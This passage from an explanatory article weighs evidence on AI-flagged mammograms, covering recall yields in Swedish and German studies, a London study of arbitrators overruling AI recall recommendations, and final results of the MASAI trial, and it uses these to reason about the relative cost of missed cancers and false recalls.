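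The Swedish and German studies give a rough idea of what happens when a programme recalls more of the women flagged only by an AI. For every 1,000 such flags, the Swedish group recalled 46 women and found about 10 cancers, while the German group recalled 173 and found about 12. The 127 additional recalls correspond to only one or two additional cancers, a yield of about 1%. The true yield could be quite different, because the studies used different software and different populations, and the German figure rests on 10 cancers. But the comparison does not support the idea that the Swedish group could have recalled many more women at a yield near 22%.

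The harm from a miss also depends on the type of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found in Germany were invasive, and all nine had markers typical of slow-growing tumours. Finding a slow-growing tumour two years earlier may help the woman less than finding an aggressive one, and Lehnen and colleagues note the possibility of overdiagnosis.

### What later screening reveals about dismissed flags

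Researchers can learn about dismissed flags only by following the women for years. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) did this with old mammograms from two London screening centres. After exclusions, it covered 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up. An AI replaced the second of the two human readers, and pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, the British equivalent of the consensus conference. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

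The arbitrators overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer. Thirteen of the cancers had been found in the original screening, 28 had appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers), and 52 had been found in the next round. So 3.9% of the women had cancer, or about one for every 25 who did not. Overruling all 2,400 recommendations was better than accepting them all only if a missed cancer is less than about 25 times as bad as a false recall.

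However, some of those recalls might not have found the cancer. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong places. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that the AI flagged 25% of future interval cancers but marked the precise lesion in only 58% of those. If we count only correctly placed marks, and assume the same proportion for the nine women without location data, about 53 of the 2,400 recalls could have led doctors to the cancer. The break-even ratio then rises from 25 to about 44. At R = 30, the arbitrators were therefore wrong to overrule the whole group if all 93 flags count, but right if only the correctly placed ones do.

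The arbitrators could also consult a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. A suspicious area that has not changed for years is less likely to be cancer. Of the 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators did not recall, 75% had earlier images, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. These figures don't show whether the earlier images helped or misled the arbitrators overall, because the 93 include only cases in which they were wrong to overrule the AI. We would also need to know how often the images led them to overrule it correctly.

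The risk may also vary widely around the 3.9% average. The AI showed the arbitrators boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so they couldn't tell its strongest flags from those barely above its cutoff. Warren and colleagues suggest adding a confidence value to each box.

### Final results from the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a whole screening process rather than individual overrides. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its final results in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a process in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images and marked suspicious areas for them.

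| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI process was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, but it doesn't show that AI lowered the rate. This result gives some reassurance about having fewer people read low-risk images. The trial didn't test leaving those images unread, because a radiologist still read every examination. It also doesn't show which individual overrides were right.

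MASAI also gives some evidence about the cost of a miss. According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Taken at face value, about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next round. The others might have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a more advanced stage, or might never have caused harm. This proportion is very imprecise because the change in interval cancers is uncertain. The more of the extra cancers that would never have caused harm, the lower the cost ratio used for recall decisions should be.
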